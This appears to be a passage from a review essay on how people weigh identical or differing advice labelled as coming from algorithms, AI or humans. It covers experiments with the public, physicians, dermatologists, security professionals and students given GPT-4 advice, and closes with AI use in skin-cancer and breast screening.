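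In the second experiment, each participant saw both labels, on different photographs. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment. It was 0.03 for easy photographs, which could have been due to chance, and about 0.07 for hard ones. The effect of difficulty was nearly the same in both experiments. Logg and colleagues had found no link between how hard people thought the task was and how much they used the advice, but their participants had all judged the same photograph. Bogert and colleagues varied the photographs, which tests the effect of difficulty better.

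The third experiment is the most relevant to review, because half of the advice was twice the correct number. People gave this bad advice less weight than the correct advice, without being told which was which. The difference was 0.11 with the crowd label and more than 0.14 with the algorithm label. Bogert and colleagues describe this as a harsher penalty for algorithms. It also means the algorithm label increased the use of correct advice more than the use of bad advice, which is what one would want from a reviewer.

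It is unclear whether this made the final estimates more accurate, because the article reports the weight on advice but not the final errors. The weights alone don't show accuracy, since someone who first guesses too low can benefit from advice that is far too high, but only up to a certain weight. Suppose a photograph shows 1,000 people, someone first guesses 600 and the advice is 2,000. With a weight of 0.1, the final estimate is 740, which is 260 too low. With 0.3 it is 1,020, only 20 too high, and with 0.5 it is 1,300, which is 300 too high.

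Bogert and colleagues also excluded participants who always adopted the advice or always ignored it. They excluded 14 people in the first experiment and, according to Bogert's dissertation, 39 in the third. The experiments therefore can't show whether the algorithm label makes some people adopt the advice every time.

The dissertation also describes an experiment on a creative task. Its 419 participants wrote captions for landscapes and cartoons, then saw a suggested caption labelled as coming from an algorithm or a crowd. The label had no clear effect on how much they changed their own captions.

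### Word puzzles: a gap that existed before the advice

One experiment seems to show that an algorithm label makes people less accurate. Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, gave 154 people 18 word puzzles. In each, they had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "ball" for "base", "room" and "bowling". After their first answer, participants could get advice from an algorithm or from the consensus of other people. Half of the advice was correct, and the rest fitted only two of the three words.

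People changed 31% of their answers when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 18% when it was labelled as coming from a crowd. They also reported more confidence in their final answers with the algorithm label. Even when the advice with that label was wrong, they were about as confident as people who had received correct advice with the crowd label. But they solved fewer of the puzzles, with 66.5% of final answers right under the algorithm label and 79.7% under the crowd label. Bogert and colleagues interpret this lower accuracy as a form of automation bias.

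But most or all of this gap existed before anyone saw any advice. The article doesn't compare the two groups' first answers, but it gives enough counts to work them out. The percentages imply that 86 people had the algorithm label and 68 the crowd label. In the algorithm group, 171 answers changed from wrong to right and 52 from right to wrong. In the crowd group, the numbers were 109 and 26. Subtracting these changes from the final results gives the accuracy of the first answers:

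| | Algorithm label | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 59% | 73% |
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 80% |
| Gain after advice | 8 points | 7 points |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 27% | 33% |
| Right first answers changed to wrong ones | 6% | 3% |

The algorithm group started 14 points behind and finished 13 points behind. Advice improved accuracy by about the same amount under both labels, so the difference in final accuracy isn't evidence that the algorithm label did harm.

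The last two rows of the table show that people in the algorithm-label group corrected a smaller share of their mistakes and changed a larger share of their right answers to wrong ones. They gained as much as the human-label group only because they had more mistakes to correct. If both groups had started at 65% and kept these rates, the algorithm group would have finished at about 71% and the human group at about 75%, a source difference of −4 points, much smaller than the 13 points in the article. Even this difference may have little to do with the label, because people who are worse at the puzzles are probably also worse at recognising a correct suggestion.

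It isn't clear why the groups started so far apart. Random assignment may have put more of the skilled solvers in the crowd group. Participants also learned the source of the advice before the first puzzle, from the instructions, so those who expected help from an algorithm may have tried less hard. Bogert and colleagues found a hint of this in the first crowd-counting experiment, where people with the algorithm label spent less time on their first guesses, but those guesses weren't significantly less accurate.

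### Newer experiments with AI labels

Most participants in these studies had little or no experience with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports a label experiment run with 505 Americans in January 2026. Each participant rated how logical 32 comments on news articles were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Experts had checked which ones did, so the researchers could compare the ratings with the experts' judgments. Some participants read that a person had written the comments, others that an AI had, and some saw no label.

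The label hardly affected the ratings of sound comments, which averaged about 3.8. Faulty comments got 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. People were much better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they thought an AI had written them than when they thought a human had. The human label seems to account for most of the difference, because ratings with the AI label were close to those with no label. People told that a human had written the comments, with or without AI help, finished about three minutes sooner on average than the others.

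This result suggests that people can be more critical of an AI than of other people, which is the opposite of automation bias. But the participants judged arguments and had no decision to make or initial answer to defend. Spotting more flaws in an AI's reasoning does not necessarily lead a reviewer to a better decision.

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* comes closer to advice taking. It describes two experiments in which people received several pieces of advice, sometimes contradictory, from humans and AI systems. When the advisers were equally reliable, human advice influenced decisions more. When the advisers differed in accuracy and people could see this, that advantage disappeared. People didn't favour the AI in either case, unlike participants in the earlier label experiments. The proposed explanation is that a preference for human advice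 is weaker when people have explicit information about each source's accuracy.

### Why pooled results point in both directions

The largest of these reviews, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), is a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that covers far more than advice. It combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive values mean a preference for AI over humans. On this scale, the label effects found by Logg and colleagues were 0.42 in the photograph task and 0.44 in the dating task.

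The average was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37), a preference for AI, in situations where people see AI as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. In all other situations it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37), a preference for humans. The meta-analysis thus attributes the conflicting findings to differences between the situations. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly found that people used the source they considered better at the task. The dating forecasts fit less well, because people gave the algorithm more weight even though someone's taste in partners would seem to call for personal treatment.

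Effects also vary widely around the two averages. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, with eight outliers removed, the middle 80% of new studies in the favourable situations should find effects between −0.14 and 0.67. A new study could therefore find a slight preference for humans even where the theory predicts the opposite.

Much of the disagreement between the meta-analysis and the label experiments comes from differences in what people were asked to do. The meta-analysis includes the experiments of Logg and colleagues and Vodrahalli and colleagues, but also studies of patients, restaurant customers, readers of machine-written news and job applicants interviewed by an algorithm. Many of these people were judging a decision or service that they could not change. A job applicant may dislike being judged by an algorithm even if a manager who can overrule it may be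 happy to use its advice.

The advice people say they prefer can also differ from the advice they use. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated their preference on ten topics, from 0 for advice from an AI to 100 for advice from a human. The average rating was 63, and only technology and software averaged below 50. The preference for human advice was strongest for dating and relationships. Participants in the earlier dating task gave more weight to the algorithm, but they were predicting a stranger's ratings, not asking for help with their own lives.

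None of these averages measures final accuracy, since they summarise only people's attitudes and behaviour towards AI and humans.

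## Identical advice labelled as algorithmic or human: professionals

Professionals may react to the two labels differently from the public, but it isn't obvious how. A radiologist can check a proposed diagnosis against the X-ray, so the label may matter less. But professionals may also see an algorithm as a rival, or trust a colleague because they know how colleagues are trained. Or they may take less advice in general, whatever its label.

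### Physicians reading chest X-rays

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared the two labels among 265 physicians in the United States and Canada. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

Each physician diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short case history, along with a proposed diagnosis and the findings that supported it. The proposed diagnosis was correct for six patients and wrong but plausible for the other two, who were chosen at random for each physician. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both advisers were described as performing as well as experts in the field.

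The physicians rated the advice from 1 to 7, based on how far they agreed with it, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. Radiologists rated it 0.53 points lower when it was labelled as AI (p = 0.001), about half the 1-point drop when the advice was wrong. The less specialised physicians rated advice labelled as AI 0.22 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated wrong advice only 0.4 points lower than correct advice, a smaller drop than among radiologists.

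But the radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not clearly affect their diagnoses. In both groups, accuracy depended heavily on whether the advice was right, and it did not differ significantly between the labels. Gaube and colleagues report that accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher after correct advice than after wrong advice among radiologists, and about 38 points higher among the others. They also report how many physicians rejected both pieces of wrong advice and how many rejected neither, which makes it possible to work out the approximate accuracy in each case:

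| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after correct advice | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 50% | 38% |
| Accuracy over all eight patients | 80% | 66% |
| Physicians who rejected both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 17% |
| Physicians who accepted both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 42% |

Expertise therefore made physicians better at telling good advice from bad, but even the radiologists accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. The physicians could have noticed these mistakes, unlike many of the large errors in Sele and Chugunova's maths task. Some of the conditions were in places where physicians are known to miss them, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, but the physicians could zoom in and adjust the contrast to look for them.

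Someone who accepted every proposed diagnosis would have been right 75% of the time. The radiologists did about 5 percentage points better. The less specialised physicians did about 9 points worse, because they rejected too much correct advice as well as accepting wrong advice. The radiologists' advantage may be overstated, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician then proposed another wrong one.

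The experiment also had no group that worked without advice. Physicians did worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but the experiment did not measure how much worse they did than they would have on their own. Some who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have missed the condition anyway.

### What the X-ray experiment can say about the label

In Gaube and colleagues' regression for radiologists, the estimated odds of a correct diagnosis differed between the labels by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval running from a small difference in the opposite direction to a factor of about 2.2. The results for the other physicians were similar. Doubling the odds would raise accuracy from 50% to 67%, so the experiment doesn't rule out a difference between the labels that would matter in a hospital. It does show that any such difference was much smaller than the effect of whether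 the advice was correct.

Gaube and colleagues suggest several reasons why the radiologists' ratings and diagnoses didn't match. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought, or they may have given answers they considered socially acceptable. The first explanation seems plausible because accepting a diagnosis is a yes-or-no decision. A radiologist who would rate a diagnosis 5.5 when it is labelled as Dr. Johnson's and 5 when it is labelled as CHEST-AI's may well accept it either way. The label could then change a decision only when the radiologist was already close to rejecting the advice.

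Professionals' stated opinions of AI advice, like the public's, may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. The physicians' confidence was more informative, since they were less confident in diagnoses that were wrong. They seem to have had some doubts about the wrong advice even when they accepted it.

The physicians may also have accepted the advice more readily because they saw the proposed diagnosis together with the X-ray. In practice, they usually look at the images before asking a colleague. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice acted as an anchor and led physicians to look for signs that confirmed it. If so, it could have had the same effect whether it was labelled as algorithmic or human.

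The setting differed from a hospital in other ways. The physicians took part online, expected to spend 10 to 15 minutes on all eight cases, and could not discuss a case with Dr. Johnson. Most were early in their careers, and the more experienced radiologists were more accurate.

### Dermatologists deciding on a biopsy

Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated their slider experiment with 37 dermatologists, who gave an answer before seeing any advice. They looked at a photograph of a skin lesion and decided whether to take a biopsy, a tissue sample that is tested for cancer. This time the advice came from an algorithm, a neural network trained on images of skin lesions, and was right 83.3% of the time. The human label was therefore the false one, whereas in the X-ray experiment, where the advice came from humans, the AI label was false.

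The results were almost identical under the two labels:

| Label | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.6% | 74.0% | 6.4 points | 29.7% |
| Human | 67.9% | 74.2% | 6.3 points | 29.8% |

Among the dermatologists, the difference in accuracy between the AI and human labels was −0.2 percentage points, practically zero. In the art task, members of the public started at about the same accuracy as the dermatologists, but the AI label raised their accuracy by 4.7 points more than the human label did. This contrast does not establish that professionals ignore the label.

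But 37 people are too few to show this. If they were split about evenly, each label had 18 or 19 dermatologists, and one person scoring 19 points higher would raise the group's average by about a point. In the regression of how often they changed their answers, the 95% confidence interval for the AI label runs from cutting the odds of a change by almost two-thirds to more than tripling them. The effects found among the public fall well inside that range. The close match in the table is therefore partly luck, since two groups this small would usually differ by more even if the label had no effect.

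More experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers. An increase of one standard deviation in years of practice cut the odds of a change by more than half, though this estimate is also imprecise. Experience had no clear effect on how far dermatologists moved when they did change their answers. This pattern fits the two-stage account of advice use, and it suggests that expertise may influence how much advice people take more than whose advice they take.

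Both groups used the advice less than they should have. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 83.3% of the time, about 9 percentage points more often than they were.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also point out that the human adviser was a stranger, while a dermatologist who wants a second opinion would normally ask a colleague they know and trust. Dr. Johnson in the X-ray experiment was a stranger too. Physicians might give more weight to advice from someone they know, and whether this improved their decisions would depend on how good the colleague was. These experiments therefore compare an unfamiliar algorithm with an unfamiliar person, and a hospital may find a larger difference in how its physicians respond to advice from its software and from its own staff.

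### Clinical experiments without a human adviser

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians in primary care and medical students diagnosed ear infections from images, first alone and then with advice from a fictitious AI. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. No group got the same advice from a person, so the study can't show how much of the gain was due to the AI label.

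Participants in the experiment were less accurate on the 3 images with wrong advice than on the 18 with correct advice, even before they saw any advice. The gap grew once they saw it, so the advice probably had an effect, but part of the final gap arose because those 3 images were harder. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing which two patients came with wrong advice for each physician.

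*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* compares experts and non-experts who used AI to diagnose Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Non-experts were more likely than experts to fix a mistaken diagnosis after a correct suggestion. Experts were more likely to abandon a correct first diagnosis that matched the AI's suggestion.

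This may not reflect an aversion to algorithms, because the experts might have treated a colleague's suggestion the same way. They may also have had fewer mistakes to correct.

### National security professionals

Logg and colleagues compared the two labels in a fourth experiment, with 70 people who worked in national security, most of them for the US government, and 301 members of the public. Participants estimated how likely three events were and the weight of the person in the photograph from the earlier experiments. They could then revise their answers after receiving advice labelled as human or algorithmic. The advice on the three events came from a forecasting tournament in which thousands of people compete to predict world affairs.

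The public again gave more weight to the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, and less than the public did overall. The label's effect differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.025). The professionals mainly lacked the public's preference for algorithms. This isn't strong evidence that they were averse to algorithms in particular, since they also discounted human advice heavily.

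Logg and colleagues measured accuracy on the three events with the Brier score. They squared the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not), once for the event happening and once for it not happening, and added the two squares. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast always scores 0.5, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 2.

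The source of the advice had no detectable effect on this score across all participants (p = 0.764), but its effect differed between the groups (p = 0.042). The professionals and the public were about equally accurate with human advice, while the public was more accurate than the professionals with algorithmic advice.

Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy because they ignored good advice. However, the advice was not consistently good:

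| Event | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | It delivered 76,230 | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016 | 12% | Sanctions followed on 29 December | 1.55 |
| The United Kingdom invokes Article 50, the formal step to leave the EU, before July 2017 | 54% | It did so on 29 March | 0.42 |

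The advice had an average score of 0.68, which is less accurate than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% to every question. It could still have helped people whose first forecasts were worse, and it helped nearly everyone who was too confident that Tesla would reach its target. But heavy discounting of the advice does not necessarily explain why the professionals did worse, because on the sanctions question, anyone who started above 12% was better off ignoring it.

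If the sanctions had come three days later, they would have missed the deadline, and the advice would have scored 0.03 on that question and 0.18 on average. Ignoring it would then have been a serious mistake. Three forecasts are too few, however many people make them, to show whether people who take more of this kind of advice are more accurate in general.

The experiment also had only 70 professionals to divide between the labels. Besides having more expertise than the public, they were nearly all men and were seven years older on average. The difference in accuracy between the groups had a p-value of 0.042, so it is not yet a reliable finding about experts, but the experiment is worth repeating with more professionals and more questions.

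The security professionals were reluctant to take advice, whereas the physicians in the X-ray experiment accepted most of the advice they saw. This difference may be due more to the design of the experiments than to the professions. The security professionals had already made a forecast and could defend it, while the physicians had to decide whether to agree with somebody else's diagnosis. The dermatologists, who also answered before seeing advice, changed only about 30% of their answers. An organisation might therefore affect how much its experts use advice more by changing when they see it than by changing its source.

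### Decisions that people have to justify

Professionals often have to explain their decisions to a manager, a regulator or a client. This could make an algorithm more attractive, because it may look objective, or less attractive, because following it may be hard to defend if it turns out to be wrong. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, were interested in managers' decisions, but they tested this with 410 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The experiment therefore covers one feature of professional work, having to explain decisions, but not professional expertise.

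Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs, a description and the prices of similar houses. Half needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. The others had to report it on a business loan application, which a loan officer would check. Participants then saw a valuation from either an estate agent called Val Jones or an online algorithm called eValEstate, and could revise their estimate. Some participants also read that 90% of the adviser's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price.

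On average, people gave both advisers a weight of 0.65. But the weights varied with the purpose of the estimate and with what people knew about the adviser's accuracy:

| Purpose of the estimate | Accuracy rate shown | Weight on advice, algorithm | Weight on advice, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | No | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Deciding whether to sell | Yes | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Reporting the value to a lender | No | 0.72 | 0.58 |
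| Reporting the value to a lender | Yes | 0.70 | 0.79 |

People who had to report the value gave more weight to the algorithm than to the estate agent when they knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, but more to the agent when they knew the accuracy rate. Knowing the rate raised the weight they gave the agent by 0.21 and barely changed the weight they gave the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of valuations that are inaccurate, and judge an algorithm more harshly than a person for such errors. They also consider the possibility that people who had to report a value already trusted the algorithm so much that there was little room for an increase.

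The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The test of whether the three factors worked together gave a one-sided p-value of 0.02, and the usual two-sided test would give just under 0.05. The loan application also created only a little extra pressure. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had to report a value rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.8, compared with 3.4 for those deciding whether to sell. A manager who could lose a job over a bad valuation might react more strongly.

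In a follow-up, 101 people, all of whom had to report a value, chose between the two advisers. When asked for an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% when asked for an accurate one. On average, participants thought people were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error. Someone who has to defend a decision may therefore choose an algorithm because it looks impartial, even if they expect a person to be more accurate.

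The experiment measured only how much participants relied on the advice. The advice was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate, so someone who first said $300,000 received a valuation of $282,000. This kept the percentage gap the same for everyone, but it also meant that the advice had no fixed relation to the real value of the house, so moving closer to it could not count as an improvement or a mistake. The small gap may also explain why participants gave the advice far more weight than the average of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across many studies.

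In two experiments on public-sector decisions, which also did not measure accuracy, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. As in the earlier research, they were not significantly more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, the prediction had more influence when it forecast poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and this effect was similar for both advisers. Reviewers may therefore respond more to whether a recommendation fits their prejudices than to its source, even when the source is an apparently neutral algorithm.

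## Advice from real algorithms and real people

The label experiments keep the advice identical, so they can't show what happens when one adviser is better than the other. In practice, algorithms are often more accurate than people and tend to get different cases wrong. How much an algorithm's better advice improves the final decision depends on whether people notice that it is better and are willing to move towards it.

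### How much of a better adviser's advantage survives

In a study by Logg and colleagues, 671 people made a visual estimate, saw advice and could then revise their answer. One group read that the advice came from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 earlier participants. The other group read that it came from one of those participants, picked at random. The algorithm's advice, an average of many estimates, was better.

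On average, participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's a weight of 0.24. By Logg and colleagues' standard, the right weights were 1.0 and 0.5. The 0.5 is the usual benchmark for advice from an equal. The 1.0 reflects that a participant's own guess adds only one more to an average of 314 guesses, so it deserves almost no weight. Participants relied more on the algorithm, the better source, but they also fell further short of the standard for it, by 0.66 compared with 0.26 for the person.

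The article reports weights rather than final errors, but an example shows what such weights could cost. Suppose people who guess someone's weight are typically off by 20 pounds, and their errors are independent of one another:

| Adviser | Adviser's typical error | Final error with the weights people gave | Final error with the recommended weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm (average of 314 guesses) | 1.1 pounds | 13.2 pounds | 1.1 pounds |
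| One person | 20.0 pounds | 15.9 pounds | 14.1 pounds |
| Algorithm's advantage | 18.9 pounds | 2.7 pounds | 13.0 pounds |

The algorithm has an initial advantage of almost 19 pounds, but only about a seventh of it remains in the final estimate. Less would be lost if people tended to misjudge the photograph in the same direction, because averaging doesn't remove a shared error.

The standard of 1.0 is also demanding. Participants read only that the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's estimates, and many may not have known how much averaging improves accuracy. It isn't clear that the number 314 affected them at all. They gave the algorithm 0.10 more weight than the person, but in the earlier photograph experiments, where the advice was identical, the algorithm label alone added 0.15.

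People seem to respond more to an adviser's quality when they can see whether its advice was right. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022), 596 Americans answered 50 yes-or-no questions with an algorithm's advice. After each of the first 25, they learned whether they and the algorithm had been right. Some participants had an algorithm that was right 84% of the time, while others had one that was as accurate as a majority vote of earlier participants, which was 60% to 76% depending on the task. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants followed the better algorithm about 18 percentage points more often.

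### A language model, fellow students and linguists

Few experiments have compared advice from a language model with advice from people and also scored the answers. Fu and Hanaki (2024) did so with students at Osaka University in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, and added a comparison with human experts in 2025. The students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a person had written. Ten articles were written entirely by people, ten were written entirely by GPT-2, an early language model, and ten began with human text that GPT-2 continued.

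Each student made an estimate, saw advice, and then answered again. For 45 students, the advice was an estimate by GPT-4, the 2023 model that then powered ChatGPT. The other 42 saw the first estimate of another student in their session. Fu and Hanaki scored every answer as 100 minus its distance from the truth. Answering 50 every time would have earned an average of 60.3.

| Adviser | Score of the advice | Students' first answers | Students' final answers | Weight on advice |
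|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 0.59 |
| Another student | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 0.33 |

The source difference is 0.7 points in GPT-4's favour. GPT-4's advice was only 0.2 points more accurate than the students'. The other 0.5 points come from review, which improved on GPT-4's advice by 1.3 points and on the students' by 0.8.

Fu and Hanaki conclude that GPT-4 helped students more than a peer did mainly because its advice was better. Their statistical test does find that GPT-4's advice was better, but only by 0.2 points, which is too little to explain why students gained 3.1 points with GPT-4 and 1.4 with a peer. They estimate that advice that is 1 point better raises the final score by about 0.55 points, so the difference in quality should account for only about 0.1 of the 1.7-point gap.

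The weights are a better explanation. Students moved 59% of the way towards GPT-4, fairly close to the benchmark of 50%, but only 33% of the way towards their peers, so they wasted more of their peers' advice. The GPT-4 group also started a point lower, perhaps by chance, which left more room to improve. But the difference is small, and in most of Fu and Hanaki's regressions the source of the advice had no significant effect on the final score.

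When people rely more on an adviser, their final decisions reflect more of both its good and its bad advice. In a regression that included the later sessions, a 1-point improvement in ChatGPT's advice raised the final score by about 0.7 points, compared with about 0.5 for advice from people. But when the advice was poor, students were less likely to improve with GPT-4's advice than with a peer's.

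When the advice was further from a student's first answer, the student was more likely to use it at all, but students who used it moved a smaller share of the way toward it.

In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran the experiment again with 133 more students. Some got GPT-4's advice, some estimates from students in the earlier sessions, and some estimates from 11 linguists at Japanese universities. The students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, GPT-4's 0.51 and the earlier students' 0.32.

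The linguists' advice scored 69.2 on average, compared with 72.2 for GPT-4's, and was slightly worse than what students typically managed alone. This is not a fair test of the linguists' ability, because Fu and Hanaki paid the students for accuracy but not the linguists. The students didn't know that, and they seem to have trusted the linguists because of their title. Even so, the students' final answers were not significantly less accurate than those of the original GPT-4 group, probably because advice from someone slightly less accurate than you is still useful when their mistakes differ from yours.

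Beliefs mattered here much as they did in the label experiments. Fu and Hanaki asked students whether generative AI or humans would be more accurate at this task, and students relied more on advice from the source they expected to be more accurate. Students who often used ChatGPT in daily life did not rely more on its advice. The weight students gave GPT-4's advice fell from 0.59 in the original sessions to 0.51 in 2025, when students used ChatGPT much more. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI detection had changed, but the students in the two waves may also have differed in other ways.

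These results come from students using a 2023 model to detect text written by GPT-2, which is even older. A current model might give much better advice about GPT-2's text, but current models also write text that is harder to tell from a person's. The students also had no internet access and couldn't check anything outside the article.

### Mistakes that people share with their adviser

Two advisers who are right equally often can still be wrong about different cases. Advice can correct your mistake only if the adviser doesn't make the same one. So an adviser who is right where you are wrong can help you more, but will also contradict you more often, sometimes on questions that seem obvious to you.

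Grgić-Hlača and colleagues built algorithms to test this. They first asked 305 people to judge 50 cases in one of three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person in a photograph was over 21. They then created three versions of the algorithm by reversing some of the correct answers. One version was wrong only about the cases people most often got wrong, another only about the cases people most often got right, and the third at random. Within each task and accuracy level, all three were right equally often.

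The table shows how the 596 participants in the main experiment responded. The last two columns come from a regression in the paper.

| Cases the algorithm got wrong | Advice contradicted the first answer | Contradicting advice followed | Followed when correct | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for people | 26% of cases | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 44% of cases | 31% | 37% | 21% |
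| Easy for people | 57% of cases | 26% | 36% | 12% |

People were much more willing to accept corrections from an algorithm whose mistakes resembled their own than from one that failed on easy cases. They also rated it as more useful, more predictable and more accurate, although the two were equally accurate. But it contradicted them less than half as often, so it changed only 11% of all answers, compared with 15% for the other algorithm.

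The final answers were slightly more accurate with the algorithm that failed on easy cases, though the difference was only just statistically significant. That algorithm also had much more potential to improve people's answers, because it was right on the questions they found hard. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues looked at the cases in which either the participant's first answer or the advice was right, and counted how often the final answer was right too. This share was significantly lower with the algorithm that failed on easy cases, so people wasted more of its potential.

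The researchers conclude that the type of error doesn't help people tell good advice from bad, but their regression suggests that it might. People followed correct advice 24 percentage points more often than wrong advice when the algorithm failed on easy cases, compared with 13 points when it failed on hard ones. However, this difference may be weak evidence about their judgement of the algorithm, since wrong advice is easier to reject when most people already know the answer.

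None of the advisers was a person, so the experiment did not compare human advice with algorithmic advice. Its results are still relevant to that comparison, because another person's mistakes will usually resemble your own more than an algorithm's do. If so, an algorithm has more chances to correct you than an equally accurate colleague, but you are less likely to accept each correction. The extra chances for correction might also have helped the Osaka students get more out of GPT-4, if other students' mistakes were more like their own than GPT-4's were.

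However, the algorithms in the experiment were extreme cases. A real algorithm would make some mistakes of each kind, so the difference in how people respond would probably be smaller.

### What people do after seeing mistakes

An algorithm's advantage can disappear if its mistakes lead people to choose a human's judgment instead. This happened in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion when people chose between a model's forecasts and their own. According to Logg and colleagues, it also happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and people forgave that participant's mistakes more readily than the model's. Because the model was more accurate on average, choosing the human made their predictions less accurate.

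The loss can be larger than when people review the advice, because someone who switches to a worse adviser gets none of the benefit of the better one. A reviewer who gives the better adviser too little weight still gets part of that benefit, as in the weight-guessing example.

But seeing an algorithm make mistakes doesn't always make people less willing to follow its advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants saw their algorithm get at least some of the first 25 questions wrong, yet they followed advice that contradicted them about 7 percentage points more often in the second half than in the first. The increase may have had other causes, because the second half also introduced bonuses for correct answers and removed the feedback. Still, it's hard to reconcile with the idea that a few errors are enough to destroy people's trust in an algorithm.

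Unlike the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, these participants could use the algorithm's advice case by case. Leffrang (2025), in *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, describes further evidence that experience can make people favour an algorithm. In a study set in a call centre, people who didn't know their adviser's quality were averse to the algorithm at first, while those who saw it improve steadily came to prefer it. Leffrang's own experiments suggest that the distribution of an algorithm's errors also affects how people use it. People can therefore treat two algorithms with the same average error differently if one occasionally makes a large error.

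### Support for clinicians of different skill

In medicine, how much advice improves the final decision also depends on the clinician's skill. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested support from an image-recognition network and from a crowd of clinicians. Its main finding is that good support from the network made clinicians more accurate than either the network or the clinicians alone, and that the least experienced clinicians gained the most.

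They also varied the format of the network's output. One version showed clinicians a probability for each possible diagnosis, and another divided the diagnoses into two groups. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, which reviews the study, notes that the benefit depended on how the advice was presented. A hospital that compares probabilities from its software with a one-line opinion from a colleague is therefore comparing formats as well as sources.

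The network is now old, but later research has found the same pattern. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of reviews, reports that AI support raised sensitivity, the share of cancers recognised, from 64.6% to 92.5% among generalists and from 84.2% to 86.3% among expert dermatologists. With AI support, the generalists recognised a larger share of cancers than the experts, but they also raised more false alarms than before, as their specificity (the share of harmless cases they correctly cleared) fell by 6.3%.

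These figures come from selected images in experiments, not from consecutive patients. They also include no comparison with human advice.

### Replacing one of two readers in breast screening

Breast screening allows a more direct comparison. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, so a programme can replace one with an algorithm and see whether it still finds as many cancers. The main trials replaced different parts of this process.

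In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of women screened in 2021 and 2022, an algorithm independently read each mammogram to flag suspicious images, alongside two radiologists who did not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. At the conference, radiologists discussed whether to call the woman back. Because all three readers assessed the same mammograms, the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women.

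According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist and an algorithm together found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250 (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the advice's source, since the second flag came from either an algorithm or a person, and people made the final decision in both cases. But the radiologists read without advice, so the results provide little evidence about how they weigh advice while reading. The cancer counts also leave out healthy women who were called back unnecessarily.

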